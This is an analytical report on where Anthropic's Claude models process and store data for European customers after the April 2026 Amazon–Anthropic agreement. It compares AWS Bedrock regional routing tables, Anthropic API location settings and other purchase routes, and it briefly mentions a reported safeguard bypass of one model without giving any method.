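# Claude infrastructure in Europe under the expanded Amazon–Anthropic partnership

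## What the April 2026 agreement says about Europe

Anthropic, a San Francisco company, develops and sells the Claude family of AI models. Amazon has invested in Anthropic since 2023, supplies much of its computing power, and sells access to Claude through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). European companies and public bodies that use Claude through AWS often have to know which country their data is processed in, because a regulator, contract or customer may require this information. On 20 April 2026, Amazon and Anthropic announced a much larger agreement, and each company's announcement included one sentence about Europe.

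That sentence is about inference, which means running a finished model to answer a request. Training is the computation that produces the model. Where Anthropic trains Claude doesn't affect where a customer's request goes. The location of inference matters because inference processes the customer's text with every request.

### The agreement in figures

Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technologies over ten years and secured up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity to train and run Claude. Capacity here means the electrical power the data centres draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic expected nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026, using the second and third generations of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Amazon, which had already invested $8 billion, invested another $5 billion immediately and offered up to $20 billion more, tied to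 "certain commercial milestones". The companies also announced Claude Platform on AWS, which lets customers use and pay for Anthropic's own developer platform through an AWS account.

Anthropic gave more detail in October in its S-1, the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). It owes that minimum however much it uses, and can leave only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). Amazon had invested a second $5 billion by the end of June. The remaining $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity.

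Outsiders can't learn anything about Europe from those milestones because Anthropic withheld the capacity units from the published contracts, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anthropic's firm promise to pay Amazon is public, but neither company's announcement gives European customers a right to anything.

### The wording on Europe

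Anthropic wrote, "The agreement includes expansion of inference in Asia and Europe." Amazon said the collaboration includes "a meaningful expansion of international inference in Asia and Europe". Both said the purpose was to better serve Claude's growing international customer base.

Amazon's word "meaningful" makes the promise sound bigger, but it is too vague for anyone to show that an expansion had fallen short of it. Anthropic's "agreement" is arguably the strongest word in either company's sentence, because one party can hold another to the terms of an agreement, while a "collaboration" may also include hopes and plans. It would be unwise to infer much from that difference, since the two companies may well have meant the same thing.

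Amazon's announcement also ends with a standard notice warning investors that forward-looking statements may not come true. The notice lists words that mark such statements, including "expand" and its variations. By Amazon's own terms, the European sentence therefore describes a plan, and results "could differ materially". When Amazon reported its first-quarter results, its line on the deal mentioned the five gigawatts and the Trainium chips but not Europe.

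For the agreement as a whole, the companies published amounts, chip generations and dates. For the European part they published none of these, and they were silent on other points that a customer would need:

- **Sites.** They named no country, city or data centre. Europe is also wider than the European Union: Amazon has data centres in London and Zurich, and their AWS codes begin with "eu" all the same.
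- **Megawatts.** They did not say how much of the 5 gigawatts would go to Europe. One per cent would be 50 megawatts, and that would satisfy the sentence as well as half would.
- **Chip types.** The Trainium generations in the announcements belong to the whole agreement. European inference could run on any of them, or on other hardware that Amazon owns.
- **Dates.** The target for the end of 2026 covers the nearly 1 gigawatt in total. Since the spending commitment runs to 2036, an expansion that began in 2030 would break no published term.
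- **Models.** Neither company said whether Europe would get the newest Claude models, or how soon after their release.
- **Data residency.** This is a commitment to store data, to process it, or to do both within a stated area. Neither company made one.

The last omission matters most to anyone with legal duties. More inference in Europe means more machines there, but it does not oblige Amazon or Anthropic to send European customers' requests to them. In its S-1, Anthropic described its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). It has also built software that decides which chips, at which cloud provider, handle which work (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). With such a pool, a new data centre in Europe could handle American requests at night, and European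 requests could run in America during the day, unless the customer's product rules this out.

Other announcements from the same year gave locations much more exactly than the April sentence. In August Anthropic agreed to rent $45 billion of capacity over six years from Nscale, a London firm. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* that the site is a campus in West Virginia, so a supplier's nationality is not a reliable guide to where its capacity is. On 2 December Amazon began to offer Claude on AWS AI Factories, which are Amazon-run machines inside a customer's own data centre. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), inference runs on those machines, including the processing of prompts and answers. That statement is specific enough for a lawyer to use.

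### How the press read it

Some reports kept to the companies' wording. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Anthropic Expand Strategic Collaboration* (2026) describes "an expansion of international inference in Asia and Europe", dropping only the adjective from Amazon's phrase. Others added to what the companies had said, usually by condensing it.

w.media's *Amazon expands its partnership with Anthropic with new investments* (2026) turned inference into "inference infrastructure", so that the reader pictures new buildings. Amazon could expand inference in Europe by giving Claude more of the machines it already has there. The same article dropped the words "up to" from the 5 gigawatts, and so made a ceiling into a quantity.

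Two trade publications tied the clause on Asia and Europe to Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use models from Anthropic and other developers. Converge Digest listed an expansion "across Asia and Europe via Bedrock", and DataCenterNews wrote that the added infrastructure would support Claude on Bedrock, including the extra capacity in Asia and Europe. They probably made the connection because Anthropic's text promises more capacity for Claude in Bedrock in the sentence just before the one on Asia and Europe. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic promised that the added European capacity would be for Bedrock, and Anthropic has other customers to serve from European machines, including subscribers to its own apps.

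Techzine's *Amazon is investing $25 billion in Claude developer Anthropic* went furthest, ending with the sentence "The rollout of Claude has since expanded to Asia and Europe." This describes an item in an agreement only hours or days old as already complete. The previous sentence is about the start of the partnership in 2023, so "since" may cover the three years in between. Even so, a reader who knows the deal only from Techzine would conclude that the European part needs no further checking.

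### Why the companies wanted more capacity

Anthropic attributed the agreement to growing demand. Its run-rate revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It acknowledged that growth in consumer use had hurt reliability and performance on its free, Pro, Max and Team plans, "especially during peak hours". Those plans are Anthropic's own products, and it did not report the same problems for Claude on Bedrock. The agreement would bring a useful amount of computing power within three months.

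TechRepublic's *Amazon Deepens Anthropic Partnership, Eyeing Up to $25B as Claude Demand Surges* reported that the AWS capacity as a whole would relieve the strain, while the part in Asia and Europe would support Claude's international reach. That distinction seems right. Neither company gave European law, or customers' wish to keep data in Europe, as a reason for the expansion, so reading the clause as a response to those concerns is an inference.

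The shortage continued after the April announcement. Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $68 billion and more than twice the April figure. Its computing costs grew even faster, by about 77% in one quarter. In late October, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon earnings preview* that demand for AWS exceeded supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said that customers had booked AWS's capacity for the rest of the year and most of the next.

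Anthropic also has rivals for the same chips. Amazon told investors in the spring that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027. Anthropic warned in its S-1, as Forlini noted, that its suppliers, who build AI products themselves, could "prioritize their own compute needs". Several companies will therefore want any chips that Amazon installs in Europe. This demand gives Amazon and Anthropic a reason to build there, and an equally good reason to use the capacity for the customers who press hardest for it.

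### Where a request can run

AWS groups its data centres by area into named Regions, such as eu-central-1 in Frankfurt and eu-west-1 in Ireland. A customer sends a Claude request on Bedrock to one Region, called the source Region. Inference runs in the destination Region, which may be the same one or another. The inference profile, an identifier in the request, determines which Regions Bedrock may choose as the destination.

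The destination Region is the processing location, where inference runs. The storage location is where prompts, outputs, files and logs are kept afterwards, and it can be somewhere else. For example, a hospital in Lyon might keep all its logs in France while a computer in another country processes its prompts. A supplier's promise to store data in the EU therefore doesn't limit where that data is processed.

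Bedrock offers three ways to route a request. The last column of the table follows one request that a customer sends to Frankfurt.

| Routing option | Where Bedrock may run inference | The request sent to Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|
| In-Region | Only in the single Region that the customer names | Runs in Frankfurt |
| EU geographic | In any Region of Bedrock's EU group, and nowhere outside it | May run in Frankfurt, in Ireland or elsewhere in the group |
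| Global | In any supported commercial Region in the world | May run in Frankfurt, in the United States or in Asia |

The source Region is Frankfurt in all three rows. A developer can tell from eu-central-1 in a configuration file where a request arrives, but not where Claude processes it.

Global routing gives Bedrock the most Regions in which to find spare capacity at busy times. In-Region inference limits it to one, so requests can't be sent elsewhere when that Region is full, but the customer can name a single processing location to an auditor. EU geographic routing falls between the two and suits organisations that must keep processing inside the EU but don't need it to stay in a particular country.

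The April clause could make a practical difference to customers who confine requests to one European Region or to the EU group, because new capacity helps them only if it is inside that boundary. Customers on global routing gain about as much from new capacity in Ohio as in Frankfurt.

### How to test the promise

Neither company published a starting figure for inference in Europe, so outsiders cannot measure the expansion. Customers can check the service they receive, which matters more to most of them than what caused it. Good service would not prove that the April agreement was responsible, since Amazon also adds capacity for other reasons.

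The first thing to check is which Claude models European Regions offer. If they run the same models as American Regions and get them at about the same time, the expansion is meaningful. Older models, or new ones that European customers can reach only through global routing, would suggest that it isn't.

A customer that wants a guarantee of location may want to ask whether it can fix where its chosen model processes data, by Region or by EU group, and whether it can use the logs to prove afterwards where inference ran. Where the data is stored is a separate question.

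The most direct signs of capacity are how long Claude takes to begin an answer, how fast the rest of the text follows, and how often Bedrock rejects requests. Customers should measure these at peak hours with the routing option they plan to use, because a fast result under global routing may come from machines outside Europe.

If a request kept in Europe costs more than the same request routed globally, location is a paid extra, and the customer can weigh the added cost against the obligation that keeping requests in Europe is meant to meet.

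The legal effect is the hardest of the five to judge, because adding machines does little to change it. Processing in Frankfurt can help an organisation keep personal data inside the EU, but Amazon and Anthropic remain subject to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it.

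## Checking which Claude models now run in Europe

AWS publishes a table of every model on Bedrock, with a row for each Region that accepts requests for it, so customers can check which Claude models they can use from European Regions. AWS revises the table in place, so only dated copies show what has changed. A copy from 16 March 2026, titled *Regional availability*, describes Bedrock five weeks before the agreement with Anthropic. A copy from 1 November, titled *Regional availability by models*, describes it a little over six months after the agreement.

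Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap line of Claude models, Sonnet is the middle one and Opus is the large one. Above them are Fable and Mythos, which are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while only approved organisations can use Mythos. Within a line, a higher number means a newer model.

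### How to read a row

For Opus 5 in Stockholm, AWS had these four entries in November:

| Column in AWS's table | Entry | What it means for a customer in Stockholm |
|---|---|---|
| In-Region (bedrock-mantle) | Supported | Can keep inference in Stockholm through this endpoint |
| In-Region (bedrock-runtime) | Not supported | Can't keep inference in Stockholm through this endpoint |
| Geo (bedrock-runtime) | Supported | Can keep inference within the EU group |
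| Global (bedrock-runtime) | Supported | Can let Bedrock use any supported commercial Region |

Bedrock has two endpoints (web addresses to which applications send requests) for Claude, bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle. AWS's *Claude Opus 5* page recommends bedrock-runtime for new applications "whenever possible", but a customer who needs Opus 5 to run only in Stockholm has to use bedrock-mantle instead. For Opus 5, bedrock-mantle accepts only one request format, Anthropic's Messages, while bedrock-runtime accepts three, so moving an existing application to bedrock-mantle may mean rewriting part of it.

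The Region named in a row is the source Region, which receives the request but may not process it. Counting every "supported" in the European rows will therefore overestimate the number of places in Europe where Claude runs.

The Region codes are also a safer guide than the place names next to them. AWS labeled ap-southeast-5 "Auckland" in March and "Malaysia" in November.

Eight European Regions accept requests for Claude. Frankfurt, Ireland, Milan, Paris, Spain and Stockholm are in the EU, and London and Zurich are outside it. AWS also lists a ninth European Region, in Germany, but it belongs to the separate AWS European Sovereign Cloud and had no Claude model in November.

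### March and November compared

In March, the current Claude models were versions 4.5 and 4.6. Customers in any of the eight Regions could keep requests to these models within the EU group. They could restrict requests to a single European Region only with Sonnet 4.6, and only to London.

The next table shows the strictest limits on processing location that customers could choose on 1 November. The last column shows the limits in March.

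| Model | Ireland and Stockholm | London | Frankfurt, Milan, Paris, Spain and Zurich | All eight in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | None (global) | None (global) | None (global) | Not yet out |
| Opus 5.5 | EU group | In-Region | EU group | Not yet out |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | EU group | EU group | EU group | Not yet out |
| Opus 5 | In-Region | EU group | EU group | Not yet out |
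| Sonnet 5 | In-Region | In-Region | EU group | Not yet out |
| Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | In-Region | EU group | EU group | Not yet out |
| Opus 4.6 | EU group | In-Region | EU group | EU group |
| Sonnet 4.6 | EU group | In-Region | EU group | In-Region in London, EU group elsewhere |
| Haiku 4.5 | In-Region | EU group | EU group | EU group |
| Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | EU group | EU group | EU group | EU group |

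Customers had one in-Region option for a current model in March and fourteen in November, counting each model once per Region. Within the EU, the number rose from zero to ten, with the same five models in both Ireland and Stockholm. This is the year's biggest improvement for companies that must name one EU location to an auditor.

Some of the growth may come from a change in the table. In March it had a single in-Region column, and by November it had one for each endpoint. Haiku 4.5, for example, was already on sale in March, but AWS listed no in-Region option for it anywhere in the world. In November AWS listed eight, all through bedrock-mantle. Either Amazon added all eight in between, or the March table left out an endpoint that customers could already use.

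That doubt doesn't apply to Opus 4.7 and later models, which did not exist in March. The clearest comparison is Opus 4.6 in London, which AWS did not offer in-Region in March but did offer through bedrock-runtime in November.

Frankfurt and Paris lost their in-Region Claude models between March and November. In March, customers could run Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet entirely within either Region, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet within Frankfurt. AWS's end-of-life date was 30 July for the two Sonnets and 10 September for Claude 3 Haiku in those two Regions, and no newer Claude model replaced them. Zurich also lost Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in November its only in-Region option was Claude 3 Haiku, by then several generations old. Milan and Spain had no in-Region Claude models in either month.

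Counting these older models, Europe's in-Region options rose only from twelve to fifteen. Europe gained newer models rather than more places to run them. For example, a Munich insurer that had promised its regulator to do all processing in Frankfurt could have kept that promise with Claude 3 Haiku until September. Since then, it would have had to renegotiate, move to Ireland or Stockholm, or use another developer's model.

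End-of-life dates therefore matter as well as Regions. AWS has set Sonnet 4.5's end-of-life date for 8 April 2027 and promises to keep Opus 5 available until at least 24 July 2027, a year after its launch.

### The newest and largest models

Opus 5.5 was the newest Opus model in the November table, but the only European Region where a customer could keep its processing in a single Region was London, which is outside the EU. A customer who needed processing to stay in one EU Region had to use Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, while one who only needed it to stay within the EU group could use Opus 5.5 from Frankfurt, Paris or any other EU Region.

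Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 were available through EU routing from all eight Regions, but neither had an in-Region option in Europe. American companies had no in-Region option either, because the only Region in the world with in-Region inference for either model was AWS GovCloud (US-West), which Amazon runs for American government work.

The gap may also be temporary. Haiku 5.5 arrived on AWS on 7 October, according to Amazon, less than four weeks before AWS published the November entries. Opus 5 came out on 24 July and got its in-Region option in Seoul more than two months later.

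N. Virginia has the most Claude models of any commercial Region, so it is a fair baseline for checking whether Europe gets the same models as America. In November it had in-Region inference for eight Claude models. Ireland and Stockholm each had all but three of them: Opus 5.5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The difference between the continents was much larger for Fable and Mythos. American customers could keep Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 within AWS's US group. European customers could reach all three only through global routing, so an organisation that must keep processing in the EU could not use them on Bedrock. AWS offered Mythos 5 only in N. Virginia.

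### How Europe lost Fable 5

For a few days in June, European customers could run Fable 5 within Europe. AWS launched the model in N. Virginia and Stockholm on 9 June. On 11 June, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page listed in-Region inference in Stockholm and EU routing from all eight European Regions.

Anthropic halted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Classmethod, a Japanese IT company that resells Claude, describes what happened in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Amazon researchers had reported a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic then trained a new safety classifier, a program that screens for harmful requests, and it blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the service resumed the next day.

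Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) used the words "wake-up call" in its headline. The interruption ended after about three weeks, but the European options did not return. By 26 July AWS had removed both from its *Claude Fable 5* page, leaving European customers with only global routing. AWS kept the in-Region option in N. Virginia and geographic routing for the United States. Fable 5.1, which AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page dates to 1 September, had the same routing options in November.

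AWS gave no reason on the July page. The export controls had already ended, so they can't be the direct cause. A shortage of suitable machines in Europe or caution about a second round of controls would explain the change, but both are guesses.

Even if requests had been processed in Stockholm, their data could still have been stored elsewhere. Customers had to agree that Anthropic could keep prompts and outputs for 30 days before they could use Fable 5, and AWS warned that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

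AWS can withdraw a location as well as add one, and can do so within weeks. A European customer whose application depends on one model in one Region therefore needs a second model that meets the same location rule, and should test it in advance.

### Checking models newer than the table

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, eight days after the newer copy of the table. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, lists AWS among the companies that sell Fable 5.2, but that isn't evidence of where the model runs. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) did name a location for American government customers, announcing on 30 November that approved security teams could use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud (US).

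In early December, it was still unconfirmed whether European customers could keep their Fable 5.2 requests in Europe. Given what happened to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, it would be sensible to assume global routing until AWS's page for the model shows otherwise.

The check itself takes a few minutes for any model:

1. Open AWS's page for the model and look for an inference profile that begins with "eu.". The Fable 5 page had one on 11 June and no longer had it on 26 July.
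2. Run the AWS command `list-foundation-models` for each European Region in turn, to see where Bedrock has the model in its catalogue.
3. Call `GetInferenceProfile` from the Region that will receive the requests. It returns the destination Regions that Bedrock may use at that moment.
4. Send a test request from the customer's own account, with the endpoint and profile that the finished application will use.

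The test request matters because the catalogue can list a model as active before requests to it work. On 1 July Classmethod ran the command and found Fable 5 listed as active in five Regions: N. Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo. Ireland was new to the list, and Stockholm was no longer on it. When Classmethod tried the model, a request through the US profile worked, but requests through the global profile failed from both N. Virginia and Tokyo, and bedrock-mantle returned an error in all five Regions. Less than four weeks later, AWS's page for the model showed no in-Region option for Ireland.

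AWS's own pages can also be inconsistent. The table of 1 November lists Opus 5 on bedrock-mantle in Seoul and Mumbai, but the Opus 5 page of 3 November lists it in neither. Their listings for Europe match.

### The same promise in Asia

The April sentence also named Asia, where some of the additions came with the dates, models and Regions that the April announcements lacked. Blanco (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 y Sonnet 5 llegan a Seúl y Singapur*, reported that from 29 September Bedrock offered in-Region inference for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Seoul, and for Sonnet 5 in Singapore. Customers there can use bedrock-runtime, the endpoint AWS recommends. Ireland and Stockholm had only bedrock-mantle for the same models.

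In March, AWS's routing options did not include a group for India, but it has since added one. By early August, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Claude AI In-Country Inference To India via Amazon Bedrock* reported that Anthropic would start processing requests on Indian servers within weeks, in a service aimed at banks, insurers and government agencies. By early October, the service was running for Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, according to Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home In India*. It works like EU routing but on a smaller scale. For Opus 5, Bedrock may use only Mumbai or Hyderabad.

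The tightest limits available on 1 November compare as follows.

| Model | Ireland | Mumbai | Seoul | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | EU group | None (global) | None (global) | None (global) |
| Opus 5 | In-Region | In-Region | In-Region | None (global) |
| Sonnet 5 | In-Region | In-Region | In-Region | In-Region |
| Haiku 4.5 | In-Region | India group | None (global) | None (global) |
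| Fable 5.1 | None (global) | None (global) | None (global) | None (global) |

Customers in Ireland had the widest choice, and their advantage was greatest for the newest models. A bank in Dublin could keep Opus 5.5 processing within the EU group, while a bank in Seoul had to accept processing anywhere in the world. Japan's options were closer to Europe's, with routing inside the country for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 and in-Region inference in Tokyo for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

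On the other hand, an Indian or South Korean hospital can now run Opus 5 without any request leaving the country, while a German or French hospital that uses Opus 5 on Bedrock has to let requests cross a border, at least within Europe.

### Machines, chips and the April agreement

AWS's table shows whether a Region supports a model, but not how much capacity the Region has. Counting supported models can mislead about which Region is bigger, because whether to offer a model in-Region is partly a product decision. In November, Ireland had in-Region inference for five current Claude models, while Ohio and Oregon each had it for one, Haiku 4.5. It would be odd to conclude from this that Amazon runs more Claude in Ireland than in Oregon.

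The routing destinations are better evidence of where Amazon has the machines. The AWS page for Opus 5 says that under EU routing, Bedrock may process a request sent to Frankfurt in Frankfurt, Stockholm, Milan, Spain, Ireland or Paris. A request sent to London or Zurich may run in any of those six Regions or in the one that received it. Amazon must therefore have machines that can run Opus 5 in all eight European Regions, including the six where customers cannot restrict processing to that Region.

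AWS most likely doesn't offer Opus 5 in-Region in Frankfurt because it has too little spare capacity there. In the March copy, AWS described in-Region throughput, the amount of work a customer can get through, as "limited to single-Region capacity". If customers could require that their requests run in Frankfurt, the machines there would have to handle Frankfurt's busiest hour without help from other Regions. The endpoint isn't the obstacle, because in November AWS offered Google's Gemma 4 models in-Region in Frankfurt through bedrock-mantle. AWS hasn't confirmed the capacity explanation. If it is right, an in-Region option for a current Claude model in Frankfurt would be one of the clearer signs that European capacity had grown.

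Neither the table nor the Opus 5 page identifies the chips Claude runs on. A customer can check for Trainium indirectly, because AWS also rents out machines by type and lists the types available in each Region. The names of Trainium machines begin with "trn". If one is listed for Stockholm, the chips are there, but Claude doesn't necessarily run on them. Trainium could also be there without being listed, since Amazon can keep chips for Bedrock that it doesn't rent to anyone.

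The money in Anthropic's S-1 is just as hard to assign to a region. The spending commitment is to Amazon as a whole and the published contracts omit the capacity units, so any split by continent would be a guess.

The dates make it hard to credit the April agreement with the new European entries. AWS put Opus 4.7 on sale on 16 April, four days before the companies announced the agreement. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7 is now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) promised "expanded in-region options" and attributed them to Bedrock's new inference engine, the software that distributes requests among machines. AWS named no Regions that day, so Ireland and Stockholm may have had the model from the start or got it later. Either way, Amazon was already widening the in-Region choice before the companies announced the agreement and before the period of Anthropic's new spending commitment began in May.

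The November table fits that account. The in-Region options in Ireland and Stockholm all use bedrock-mantle, and all except Haiku 4.5 are for Opus 4.7 or newer models. AWS has no bedrock-mantle column for Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. New software on machines Amazon already had could have produced much of this pattern.

The agreement could have contributed more to later entries. Anthropic said in April that useful capacity would arrive within three months, and Opus 5 came out on 24 July, just after that period ended. London's options for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 were also added after the April announcement. But Amazon would probably have put new Claude models into its European Regions without the agreement, as it did with Sonnet 4.6 in London before March.

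## Choosing among the ways to buy Claude

AWS's Region table covers only Claude on Bedrock. A European organisation can also buy Claude directly from Anthropic, through Google or Microsoft, or through a second AWS product, and each option has its own rules on where Claude runs. Opus 5 can run entirely inside Sweden for one AWS customer and anywhere in the world for another. An organisation with restrictions on where Claude can run should therefore decide how to buy it before choosing a model.

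### The routes compared

Under EU data protection law, a data processor handles personal data on a customer's behalf, and a subprocessor is another company the processor brings in to do part of that work. The table is current as of late November 2026 and covers every model except Fable and Mythos, which have separate terms.

| Route | Who runs Claude | Whose contract applies | Where inference can run | Storage location |
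|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | AWS's | One Region, the EU group or worldwide | The source Region |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic's, alongside AWS's service terms | US or worldwide | No European commitment |
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic's | US or worldwide | US |
| Claude Enterprise | Anthropic | Anthropic's | US or worldwide | Ask Anthropic, as the inference setting doesn't cover it |
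| Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Google's, plus any Anthropic terms | A European region or worldwide | The chosen region |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Anthropic | Confirm with Anthropic | US or worldwide | No European commitment |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic is the processor; Microsoft bills through Azure | US or worldwide | No European commitment |
| Microsoft Copilot | Anthropic, as Microsoft's subprocessor | Microsoft's | Outside Microsoft's EU boundary, with a move inside promised by the end of 2026 | EU and EFTA |

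Bedrock is the only option where AWS runs the models and is the sole processor of prompts and answers. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, the setup guide for the other AWS product, directs regulated organisations that need this to Bedrock. According to AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*, data "remains stored only in the source Region" even when EU routing sends a prompt to another Region for processing.

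Google Cloud sells Claude in two versions. Google manages one, which Anthropic's *Data residency* groups with Bedrock as a partner-operated platform. Anthropic manages the other and offers the same two inference choices as on its own API. A price quote for "Claude on Google Cloud" could mean either version. Anthropic's naming adds to the confusion, because it calls the Google service Vertex on one page and Agent Platform on another.

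The Claude Enterprise plan gives a large organisation's staff the Claude apps, including the programming tool Claude Code. It has one location setting, available only on usage-based plans and described in Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization*. The setting keeps inference in the United States for the whole organisation. When it is off, requests may run in other parts of the world. The setting does not affect where Anthropic stores data or where a connected service such as Slack processes it.

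Companies can buy Claude Enterprise through AWS Marketplace, AWS's shop for other firms' software. An AWS bill can therefore include three Claude products, and only Bedrock has a European processing option.

In return for that option, Bedrock customers get new models and features on AWS's schedule, whereas Anthropic usually releases them on its own API and on Claude Platform on AWS the same day. Bedrock also lacks some tools that Anthropic's platform offers, such as ready-made skills for producing Word and PowerPoint files.

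### Anthropic's two location settings

Developers who use Anthropic's own API have two location settings. The first, `inference_geo`, determines where inference runs. They can set it for each request or as a default for a workspace, which is a section of the customer's account. The second, workspace geo, determines where Anthropic stores data and does related work such as converting images and running code.

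In late November, `inference_geo` accepted only "us" and "global", and workspace geo accepted only "us". European customers could have their data processed either in the United States or anywhere, but they could not choose where it was stored. These options had not changed since August, when Cornelißen (2026) told German readers in *EU-Region für Claude* that no European workspace existed.

"Global" is the default, and it can include Europe. If the April agreement has put more machines there, some requests to Anthropic's API from France or Germany probably run on them already. However, customers can't require their requests to run in Europe.

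Administrators can restrict a workspace to certain locations, and the API then rejects any request that specifies another. A company can use this to keep processing in the United States, at a higher price than global routing, but it can't keep processing in Europe, because the only options are the United States and global. US-only processing is unavailable for Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Anthropic warns that requests to these models return an error if they include `inference_geo`, the parameter that sets the location.

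Customers choose the workspace geo when they create a workspace and can't change it afterwards. If Anthropic adds a European value, existing customers who want to use it will have to create new workspaces and move their files into them. A company that expects to need European storage later should keep its own copies of the files it uploads.

### What choosing Dublin changes

AWS (2026) described Claude Platform on AWS as a product for customers who "do not have specific regional data residency requirements". The same notice, issued when the product went on sale on 11 May, listed Dublin, London, Frankfurt, Milan, Zurich, Paris and Stockholm among its Regions. Anthropic had announced the product in April together with the expansion of European inference, and the most common mistake is to expect the product to benefit from that expansion.

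Both statements are accurate, because the Region here determines the address that receives requests, not where Claude runs. Suppose a software firm in Cork creates a workspace in Dublin, the Region that AWS's Bedrock table calls Ireland. Its application sends each request to an address containing eu-west-1. AWS checks who is calling and what they may do, and then Anthropic processes the request. Unless the firm has set `inference_geo` to "us", Claude may run in any data centre that Anthropic operates worldwide.

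Choosing Dublin does settle a few things:

- **The address.** Applications can reach a Dublin workspace only through the Dublin endpoint.
- **The private connection.** A customer that wants to keep its traffic to AWS off the public internet sets up the link in Dublin.
- **The encryption key.** A customer that supplies its own key must keep it in the same Region as the workspace.
- **Permissions and reports.** Administrators can grant access, and see usage and cost, separately for each workspace and so for each Region.

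An encryption key in Ireland is useful, but the data it protects may be stored in another country. Anthropic ties every workspace to one AWS Region and says it stores the contents on AWS infrastructure, but it doesn't name a country. The only workspace geo it offers is the United States, so a customer should assume that the files in its Dublin workspace are stored in the US unless Anthropic confirms otherwise in writing.

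Anthropic may process requests and store data outside AWS for workspaces created before 18 September 2026. A customer with an older workspace who needs everything on AWS should create a new one, although doing so does not determine which country the data centres are in.

The two companies also describe the contract differently. Anthropic says it is the data processor for prompts and answers, and that AWS's role covers only billing and identity data. In a June version of its guide, AWS called both companies "independent data processors" and said its service terms governed the product and Anthropic's terms also applied. These descriptions are compatible if each company processes different data, but a data protection officer should still ask for a written list of what each company handles.

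Anthropic also notes that Claude Platform on AWS and Bedrock have separate capacity, so customers can use one as a backup for the other. An organisation that has promised EU processing shouldn't do this, because if Bedrock's EU group were full and the application switched to the backup, requests could run anywhere in the world.

### The European residency that Anthropic advertises

Anthropic advertises European data residency. On its regional compliance page, *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*, it invites customers to choose where they store and process data, and mentions processing within the EU. The offer is "Available on AWS Bedrock, GCP Vertex, and Microsoft Foundry", so it depends on the partners' clouds and excludes Anthropic's API, Claude Enterprise and Claude Platform on AWS.

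The page has conflicting information about Foundry, Microsoft's service for developers who use AI models through its Azure cloud. A table marks Foundry in Europe as "Coming soon", but in the questions and answers further down, Anthropic tells European customers that they can already select "country-specific deployment options" through all three partners.

The table is right, since Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists two deployment types, one that processes requests worldwide and one that keeps them in the US. Microsoft and Anthropic may also be further from setting a date for Europe than they were. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), published in July, quotes the same table as listing Europe as "Coming 2026", but the version that includes Opus 5, which came out on 24 July, gives no year.

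"Country-specific" overstates what even Bedrock offers. Bedrock can keep the three models Anthropic names on the page (Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5) within one EU country only if that country is Ireland or Sweden.

### Claude through Microsoft

Foundry customers can run into the same problem as the firm in Cork. InfoQ reported that a developer could deploy Claude in Sweden and get a European address, even though the deployment type allowed inference anywhere. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, Anthropic operates the inference and is the data processor, even when the models run on Azure. Automatic safeguards may flag content for Anthropic's staff to review, and that content then leaves Azure.

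InfoQ also quoted an anonymous consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, had banned Claude on Foundry because of where the data goes. This is a single unverified account, but any bank that requires data to be processed in Europe would have the same reason. In late November, Anthropic still mentioned only the American data zone for Foundry in its residency documentation.

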